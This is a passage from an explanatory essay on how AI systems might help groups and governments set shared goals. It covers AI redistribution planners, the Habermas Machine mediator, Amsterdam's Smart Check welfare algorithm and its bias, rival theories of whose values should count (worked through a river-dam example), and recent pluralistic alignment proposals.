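The researchers then trained a new AI planner on the larger set of data. It achieved a higher total than the formula, which was the designers' objective, but with more inequality. The players preferred the formula. They thought it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and would rather have played under it again. The comparison wasn't quite fair, though, because players read an explanation of how the formula worked, while the instructions for the AI stated only its goal, so some of the preference may have been for the explanation.

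This study goes further than the vote-winning experiment in that its planner has a memory and must keep a resource from running out. Groups that played three games in a row with a retrained version earned more each time as they got used to it, while groups with proportional shares earned less. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) moves the problem to a network in which each participant is also a local pool and exchanges resources only with neighbours. This is closer than a single shared pool to how farms along a canal share water.

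In both the game and its simple formula, the planner always has an exact figure for how much is left in the pool. Canada's fisheries department, by contrast, overestimated its cod stocks for years. A manager who made the same mistake with this formula would treat the pool as full and share equally with everyone when the situation called for strictness. The learned fishing rules that researchers have tested in simulations also depend on stock estimates.

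### A mediator trained for endorsement

The other experiment dealt with opinions instead of money. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a mediator called the Habermas Machine, which is designed to write a statement that the members of a group will endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

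Groups of about five people in the UK considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. As in virtual democracy, the system then combined the predicted rankings with a social choice rule to pick a winner. Under this rule, near-identical drafts can't split the vote. Participants ranked the best drafts themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and received a revised version.

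The comparison with human mediators involved 439 participants in 75 groups. One randomly chosen member of each group served as the mediator and received some training and a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the person's 44%. The AI's statements were about a fifth longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. The AI therefore had a modest lead over motivated amateurs. The experiment didn't include professional mediators, and the human mediators couldn't revise their statements after criticism.

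Criticism improved the AI's statements. Participants chose its revised statement over the first one about two-thirds of the time. People might favour whatever they see last, so the researchers ran another test in which some revisions came from a version of the AI that was not given the criticisms. Groups ranked those revisions below the ones that used the criticisms.

The values in a statement come mainly from the participants, but the system selects the statement by predicting their preferences and combining the predictions under a rule its designers chose. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, notes that the predictions may be less accurate for some people, such as those who express themselves less clearly or don't write in standard English. The system would then count their votes towards statements they didn't want. An earlier version could combine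 predictions by adding up everybody's approval or by considering only the person who disagreed most, and these rules can favour different statements.

The evidence on minorities is better than one might expect from a system that seeks approval. According to the essay, the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave the minority view more than proportional weight. But outside judges saw no difference between the AI and the human mediators in whether their statements included the minority's view. Support for the majority position also rose during the deliberation.

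Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and if the dissenter joins the majority, it scores 100. AI mediation raised this score, while exchanging opinions without it did not. The researchers found no sign that the AI's own biases explained the shifts. But the score rises by the same amount whether the dissenter heard a good argument or got tired of being alone. Training the AI on people's endorsements has a similar weakness, because people may endorse a statement either because it reflects their views or because it changed them.

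A statement can also win approval by being vague. The outside judges rated the AI's statements as more informative than the human mediators', so the AI wasn't simply producing platitudes. But it only had to write a statement, while a governing system has to set specific figures, such as a tax rate.

A post on the Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* page praises the statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democracy. In the experiments, people wrote to the machine in private and didn't talk to one another. This prevents shy people from being talked over, but people who have argued face to face may be more willing to keep an agreement afterwards. The study didn't test whether people stuck to what they had endorsed.

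Tessler and colleagues say that such a system needs participants who represent the wider population and take part in good faith. Their two language models were versions of Chinchilla, which the essay calls small and dated. Newer chatbots could do both jobs with suitable instructions, which would make the system much easier to build.

### From a game to a government

The redistribution rules depend on knowing how much each person has. The planners in the two money games had this information, but governments often don't. In the round shown earlier, under the rule based on the fraction contributed, the richer player got 3.9 coins back for giving 5 of his 10. If he could have hidden the other 5, he would have appeared to give everything and would have got 6.8. The players couldn't hide their coins, but a family can hide a motorbike before a poverty survey to appear poorer.

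People could also try to influence the training. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behaviour will shape a rule may act differently to get a better one. They also point out that designing a good rule requires an accurate model of how people will behave under it, but nobody can observe that behaviour until the rule exists. Repeating the cycle of training and testing helps in a game that lasts half an hour. A government that did this with income tax might wait years for each round of data, and in the meantime people would change jobs, move abroad or hire accountants to reduce their tax.

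The stakes were also small, since the vote-winning study paid at most £8. But its players voted after trying both rules, which real voters can rarely do. Boston's families, for example, had to judge a timetable from a list of start times. If a city could try two versions of a policy in different districts and let people experience both before choosing, its vote would be better informed than most.

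Koster and colleagues reject the idea of an "AI government" and describe their method as a way to design policies, which elected representatives would then decide whether to adopt. They also note that their players didn't know which referee was an AI and might have preferred a human one if they had known. Tacchetti and colleagues add that learning from votes leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership. The participants in both money games came from the UK and the US, and the pool study collected no data on their age, sex or income, so nobody knows whether its rule suits some groups better than others.

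The most useful result for a government may be the simple formula from the pool experiment. An AI searched a huge range of strategies, and people worked out what made its strategy succeed and reduced it to a one-line rule. Officials could publish such a rule, critics could check how it affects a particular household, and a legislature could change the exponent. They could do none of this with a neural network that nobody can explain. Compared with the network, the simple rule lowered the total little or not at all.

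Public argument over a formula can work without AI, but it is slow. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how critics in the United States objected in the early 2000s that the system for allocating donated kidneys might be unfair to the elderly and to some demographic groups. Doctors, patients and campaigners argued over successive versions for 20 years before they had a new formula, which used ten variables and was praised by both doctors and patient groups. An AI mediator that drafts statements in seconds could shorten the writing, but people would still need time to learn how each version of the formula would affect patients.

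## Five answers to whose values should count

Somebody has to decide whose wishes go into the objective, even if a mediator helps people state what they want and a rule divides the pool well. Political philosophers and economists have defended at least five answers. The river authority's choice between two dam plans shows how they differ. In this example, p, the chance that plan A destroys the fishery, is 20%. The city households gain 9,000 points in total under A and 5,400 under B, while the fishers can expect to lose 3,200 under A and nothing under B.

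| Whose values count | Choice at p = 20% |
|---|---|
| Everyone's, summed equally | Plan A, by 5,800 to 5,400 |
| Extra weight for those who bear the losses | Plan B, if their losses count more than 1.125 times |
| A veto for those who bear the losses | Plan B, unless the fishers accept a payment |
| A lawful public authority's | Depends on the goal the law sets |
| The smallest competent community's | Depends on whether that is the fishing villages or the whole valley |
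| Principles that everyone could accept | Probably plan A with full compensation, or plan B if no payment is enough |

### Adding up everyone's welfare

The best argument for the plain sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He assumed that each person has consistent preferences among risky prospects. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown what this implies. If a person's preferences meet four conditions, she chooses as if she gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the prospect with the highest expected utility. Harsanyi also assumed that society's preferences are consistent in the same way, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities,

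w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

If society must also agree whenever some people prefer an option and nobody opposes it, all the weights are positive.

Other rules can reject an option that everyone prefers. Suppose a society always helps whoever ends up worst off. It can toss a coin that gives either Ann or Ben 10 points and the other nothing, or it can give each of them 4 points for certain. Both prefer the coin toss, because it is worth 5 points to each on average and the points already reflect how much they dislike risk. But the toss always leaves one of them with nothing, so the society gives them 4 points each, against the wishes of both people it was trying to help.

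The theorem doesn't show that the weights should be equal. To get equal weights, Harsanyi also assumed that society should treat people symmetrically and that their utilities can be compared on one scale. The river authority assumed the latter when it treated a point as worth the same to everyone.

Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 that the sum ignores whether the process of allocation is fair. If two patients have an equal need for one kidney, the sum is the same whether the hospital tosses a coin or gives the kidney to the first patient on the list. Most people think the coin is fairer. Diamond concluded that society's preferences needn't be consistent in Harsanyi's sense.

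A more important problem on the river is that Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that when people disagree about probabilities as well as values, conditions like Harsanyi's generally can't all hold. The fishers are convinced that plan A will ruin them, while the authority thinks the chance is 20%. Adding up everyone's values at p = 20% therefore applies the authority's beliefs to the fishers' values. That may be right if the authority's biologists know more, but the theorem doesn't justify it.

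### Extra weight or a veto for those who lose

John Rawls objected that adding up everyone's gains and losses treats a society as if it were one person. Someone can sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later because she gets the benefit, but a fisher who loses his living so that a city can have water gets none of that water.

One response is to give some people's losses a larger welfare weight. Under what Derek Parfit called "the Priority View", a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Giving extra weight to whoever loses is slightly different, because it would protect a fisher who also owns a hotel, while a rule that weights poverty would not. With either rule, the size of the weight is hard to choose. People who agree that the fishers deserve extra weight may still disagree about whether it should be 1.1 or 2, and in the river example that choice determines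 which plan is selected.

A veto removes the need for that number. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued that a parliament should approve spending only with near unanimity, and only together with the taxes to pay for it, so that nobody has to pay more for something than it is worth to them. A veto also means the authority doesn't have to measure the fishers' losses. The fishers know what the river is worth to them better than any survey could measure it, and they can refuse any offer that falls short.

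But people with a veto can ask for more than they would lose. The city would gain 3,600 points from A instead of B, and the fishers could demand nearly all of that gain. If each of the 100 fishing households had its own veto, any one could hold out for a better deal, and the plan might fail even though everyone stood to gain.

Who gets the veto also depends on the starting point. If plan A is already in place, moving to plan B would take 4 points from each city household, so the city would hold the veto. The rule would then protect plan A, which it would have blocked in the other case.

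### Can money replace a fishery?

Under plan A, the city households could give the fishers 3,200 points to make up for their expected loss. The city households would keep 5,800 points, or about 6.4 each, compared with 5,400, or 6 each, under plan B. So on average, both groups could do at least as well under plan A.

A flat payment of 32 points covers each fishing household's loss only on average, though. If the fishery survives, the household loses 20 points and ends up 12 ahead, but if it collapses, the household loses 80 and ends up 48 behind. The city could instead promise 20 points if the fishery survives and 80 if it collapses. The average payment is the same, but the city carries the risk. The city's households would keep 7.8 points each if the fishery survives and 1.1 if it collapses.

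Because the payment depends on the outcome, the two sides also don't have to agree on p. The fishers end up even whatever happens, so they no longer need to convince anyone that the fishery will collapse. The city has to back its estimate with its own money. If its officials privately believed p was 40%, the promise would cost them 4,400 on average, leaving 4,600, and they would do better to choose plan B.

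The value of the promise depends on the rules for paying out. A collapse may take ten years, by which time the city may have other priorities. Somebody would also have to decide whether the dam caused it. Scientists still argue about what killed Newfoundland's cod, and a city that would owe 8,000 points if the dam were at fault would have a strong incentive to blame the weather.

There may also be no payment that would be enough. The figure of −80 is meant to include everything a household loses, so a payment would have to be worth 80 points to the household to make up for it. Money can replace the income from fishing and help pay for new boats or restoring another stream. It can't easily replace a town where most people fish, or the knowledge of which gravel beds dry out first, which will disappear if no children learn it. The children also can't agree to the sale.

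If it takes r points of money to make up for one point of loss, full compensation costs 3,200r. The city still prefers plan A if that is below 3,600, which again means r must be below 1.125. Compensation is therefore a good solution when most of the loss is income. When it isn't, a fisher may turn down a generous offer to bargain for more, or because no amount of money could make up for the loss, and the authority can't always tell which.

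### A veto on Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went ahead with a new algorithm after the people with most to lose from it asked the city to stop, so its experience can help test the case for a veto. The algorithm, Smart Check, picked out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can ask for bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of the investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how officials began designing the system in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. That year it emerged that the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to profile them.

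The city took unusual care. Its model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The model's design let staff see how each characteristic affected the score. Officials consulted the city's data protection bodies and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, a public record of Dutch government algorithms, one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision.

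The Participation Council, a 15-member body that included welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed the experiment. Officials presented the plan in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings. They dropped some characteristics, including age, after the council's comments. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate, an objection that choosing better variables couldn't resolve.

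Tests in May of that year showed that the model was biased. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures for the original version.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
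| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row suggests a bias against Dutch applicants, and the other rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants. No adjustment was likely to remove the disparity in every row. The share of a group that the model wrongly flags equals the share it flags multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong. If the model flags a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, the city can equalise the second row only if flags on non-Dutch applicants are wrong less often, and then a flag means something different for each group. Officials made a defensible value judgment when they chose to equalise the second row because it spreads the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

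They then changed how much each past case counted in training, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared in tests. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. When the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, the bias came back in the other direction. The model was now 22% more likely to flag a woman wrongly than a man, and it also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly any better at finding real problems. In November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said that he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. (openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen measures, which is hard to square with these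 findings.)

A veto would have ended the project in March 2022, saved some of the roughly €500,000 the city spent, and spared the people the model wrongly flagged in the pilot. On these facts the council was right, at least about this model, but it would presumably also have vetoed a model that worked. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported the idea.

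A veto over new systems would also have left the old process in place. While building Smart Check, the city measured its caseworkers' decisions and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, told the journalists that she and her colleagues had always said the existing process was discriminatory. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that going back to the caseworkers was also a decision. If welfare clients get a veto, they should probably also be able to demand a review of current practice.

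A veto would also need firmer legal protection than the Participation Council had. In 2024, Amsterdam's city government published the repeal of the ordinance that the council was based on. By October 2025, the city had an advisory council on the same welfare law, with clients or their representatives in at least six of up to twelve seats. Advice from such a body can improve a system, as it did with Smart Check, but the city is free to ignore the advice.

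### Goals set by a lawful authority

Groot Wassink could stop the pilot because he held public office and answered to the city council. That is the main attraction of letting a lawful authority set the goals. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that people who disagree about justice still need a common decision, and that a vote among elected representatives respects each citizen's view even when that view loses. The authority can set the welfare weights without finding the correct ones, as long as it has the right to choose them and citizens can remove it if they dislike the result.

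In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) apply a similar argument to technology. They warn that when agencies build values into software, governments and companies can hide their aims, and the public stops examining the choices because they are buried in technical details. They therefore argue that choices between conflicting public values should come from a democratic process, and they recommend designs that leave values open to change where possible. This goes further than the Albanian court's requirement that a human official stay responsible for each decision, because an official can be responsible for a choice that nobody debated.

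Amsterdam's elected council came close to that position. Elisabeth IJmker, one of its members, learned about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work on it, and felt that officials were informing the council instead of asking it. She said the city had followed many protocols without deciding what it thought of profiling people at all.

Even a well-informed majority can neglect a minority, and the city would easily outvote the fishers in an election for a council to run the river. The law might still protect the fishers, for instance by forbidding plans that endanger a fish stock, and the authority would then have to choose B. But if the law requires it to maximise total benefit, it has to choose A. This answer therefore makes the choice legitimate but doesn't ensure that it is fair.

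Whether the fishers can enforce that protection depends on how the law is written. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) distinguish a duty that an agency owes to its superiors from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document says that it creates no enforceable right, so someone who never gets the notice cannot sue under it. Such duties can also be withdrawn quickly. A 2024 US federal memorandum required agencies to offer notice and a way to opt out, and its replacement in April 2025 dropped both.

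### The smallest competent community

Another answer is to let the smallest community that can handle a decision make it. The European Union's treaties include a version of this principle, called subsidiarity, for matters outside the Union's exclusive powers. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom provided much of the evidence for it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described irrigation systems, pastures and fisheries that their users had managed for generations, often under rules they wrote and enforced themselves. These users have the local knowledge that Hayek and Scott valued, and they live with the results of their mistakes.

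The difficulty is deciding which community is "competent." The fishing villages know the river best, and on their own they would choose plan B. But that choice would leave the city 3,600 points worse off, and a community that can impose losses on outsiders isn't competent to decide alone. The city isn't competent to decide alone either, for the same reason. The smallest community that includes everyone affected is the whole valley, where the city has nine-tenths of the households, so subsidiarity leads back to the river authority and its majority.

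It's more useful for dividing a decision into parts. The authority could set the yearly total, let the fishers choose the weeks in which the river must stay high, and let the city decide how to ration its share. This might produce a better plan than A or B if the fish need the water for only a few weeks. But it wouldn't settle the yearly total, which is what the two groups disagree about.

Ostrom was aware of such limits. The successful cases she studied had clear boundaries around the resource and its users. For larger systems, she described nested organisations, with local groups inside regional ones. The Colorado River has had nested organisations for a century, but the states in its two basins still can't agree on who should take less water.

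### Principles that people with different values can accept

Under each answer so far, the losers may have no reason to accept the result except that they lost. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel argues that the task is to find fair principles that people would endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, without anyone having to prove which beliefs are true. He considers several ways of finding such principles, including a shared commitment to human rights, the choices people would make if they didn't know their own position in society, and democratic methods of combining their views. *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, develops the idea, arguing that what an AI system does needs a justification that the people it affects could accept, and that the right principles are those that a fair process produces.

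Choosing without knowing one's own position sounds decisive, but on the river it gives two answers. Someone with an equal chance of being in any of the 1,000 households expects 5.8 points from plan A and 5.4 from plan B. Harsanyi, who used a similar thought experiment, would choose A. Rawls thought that people in this situation should look at the worst position they might end up in. Under A that is a fishing household that has lost 80 points, so they should choose B. (Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, and might not have applied the method to a dam.)

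Compensation narrows the disagreement. Both groups might accept the principle that a plan may impose a serious loss on a minority only if the people who gain compensate for it. The fishers might accept it because it would protect them from ruin, and the city's households because they may be in the minority in a later dispute. Plan A with payments that depend on the outcome would satisfy the principle if money can replace what the fishers lose. Otherwise, the principle favours plan B.

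Applying such a principle is hard, however. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case. He cites research on the comparisons people make to help train AI models, which found that the given principles conflicted or favoured neither answer in a substantial share of cases. On the river, someone would have to decide what counts as a serious loss and when a payment has made it good. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant, drew a similar lesson from Smart Check. Everyone can agree that the city shouldn't discriminate, but that doesn't determine which row of the table to equalise.

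Some people will also reject the principle itself. A person who holds the river sacred may find an offer of money for it insulting. A city taxpayer may think the water belongs to everyone and the fishers have no claim to be paid. Both views are reasonable enough that it would be an exaggeration to call the principle acceptable to everyone, though it may still be acceptable to more people than any rival principle.

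### What alignment theorists propose

Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the right goals, used to write mostly about "human values" in general. Several recent proposals start from the fact that people's values conflict.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Vincent Conitzer and others, looks at how companies train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. When these people disagree, the training combines their views, usually by a method nobody chose. The paper argues that developers should draw on social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the replies. Arrow's theorem means that every method of combining rankings has defects, but developers could at least know which defects they had accepted. This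 would be the most direct way to show how much weight different people's views receive.

Joel Leibo and his co-authors (2025) doubt that there is one set of values to find, and they reject the assumption that reasonable people would converge if they talked for long enough. They would have AI systems follow the norms of each setting, and let different communities adapt and oversee the systems they use. This is close to subsidiarity and shares its weakness. Separate systems can advise the fishing villages and the city according to their own norms, but the two share one dam and need a single decision about how to run it.

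*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which would represent people's preferences along with the reasons behind them and how people's values support one another. A ranking of plans shows that the fishers prefer B to A but not why, and it can't distinguish a lasting commitment from an impulse or an addiction. A thick model might record that fishing matters because it keeps families in the town. An official who knew that could see that jobs in the town might help more than cheques. The paper also calls for aligning institutions along with AI, since a system that serves its operator perfectly can still harm everyone else.

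Proponents of this approach acknowledge that it is still mostly theoretical. It also gives a lot of power to whoever separates real values from passing tastes. A city household may want a green lawn out of habit, or because the grandchildren play there. If the model classes the lawn as a passing taste, it reduces the household's say without a vote.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom. LaCroix uses the economic term "principal" for a person on whose behalf somebody else acts, and he includes the people a system affects as well as its owners. A system can fail because its objective is wrong, because people can't see what it is doing, or because it serves some principals at others' expense. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. Smart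 Check was far more open than most such systems, but the council still thought it served the city at clients' expense. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to keep managing these conflicts, since no design can remove them. His framework helps identify where a dispute lies, but it doesn't determine which principal should prevail.

### Rules inherited from the developer

A government that builds a system on a general-purpose language model also gets the values the developer trained into the model. The two best-known statements of such values are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic published a new version of the constitution in January 2026.

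Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some rules that no customer can change, and let customers direct the model's work within those limits. On contested political and moral questions, both want the model to be even-handed by default. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. It explains the reasons for most of the guidance in its constitution and asks Claude to favour ways of acting that a wide range of people could reasonably accept, which is close to Gabriel's answer. OpenAI emphasises a chain of command, in which its own rules outrank those of the business using the model, and those outrank the user's. In 2025 OpenAI also asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should respond to questions involving contested values. It compared their judgements with the Model Spec and changed some passages, but the company decided which changes to accept. *Pluralism in AI Governance*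 (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes a more demanding proposal, "public constitutional AI", under which citizens would draft the principles themselves, for example in assemblies.

Edelman and colleagues call both companies' approaches "values-as-text", because both state values in ordinary language and rely on the model to interpret them. They expect vague principles to fail in new situations and to need constant patching. Detailed rules have a similar problem in cases nobody foresaw, which is a reason to test what the model does as well as read what its developer wrote.

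Even-handedness also works better in conversation than in government. A chatbot can explain the case for each plan and let the reader decide, but a system that controls a dam has to choose one. Neither company's document specifies how to weigh a fisher's loss against a city household's gain. The fishers aren't the model's developer, operator or user, so if their complaint reaches the system in a report, both companies want the model to treat it as information rather than an instruction.

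The river authority can state its own rate instead of relying on an inherited one. It can also test which rate the system is using by describing the same two plans many times, changing only the fishers' expected loss, and noting where the system switches from A to B. If the system counts everyone equally, it should switch when the loss reaches 3,600. If it switches at 1,800, it is counting the fishers' losses double. Razeghi warns that tests on prepared examples can miss failures that appear only in a model's answers in real use, so the authority should repeat the test with the reports and letters its staff actually send.
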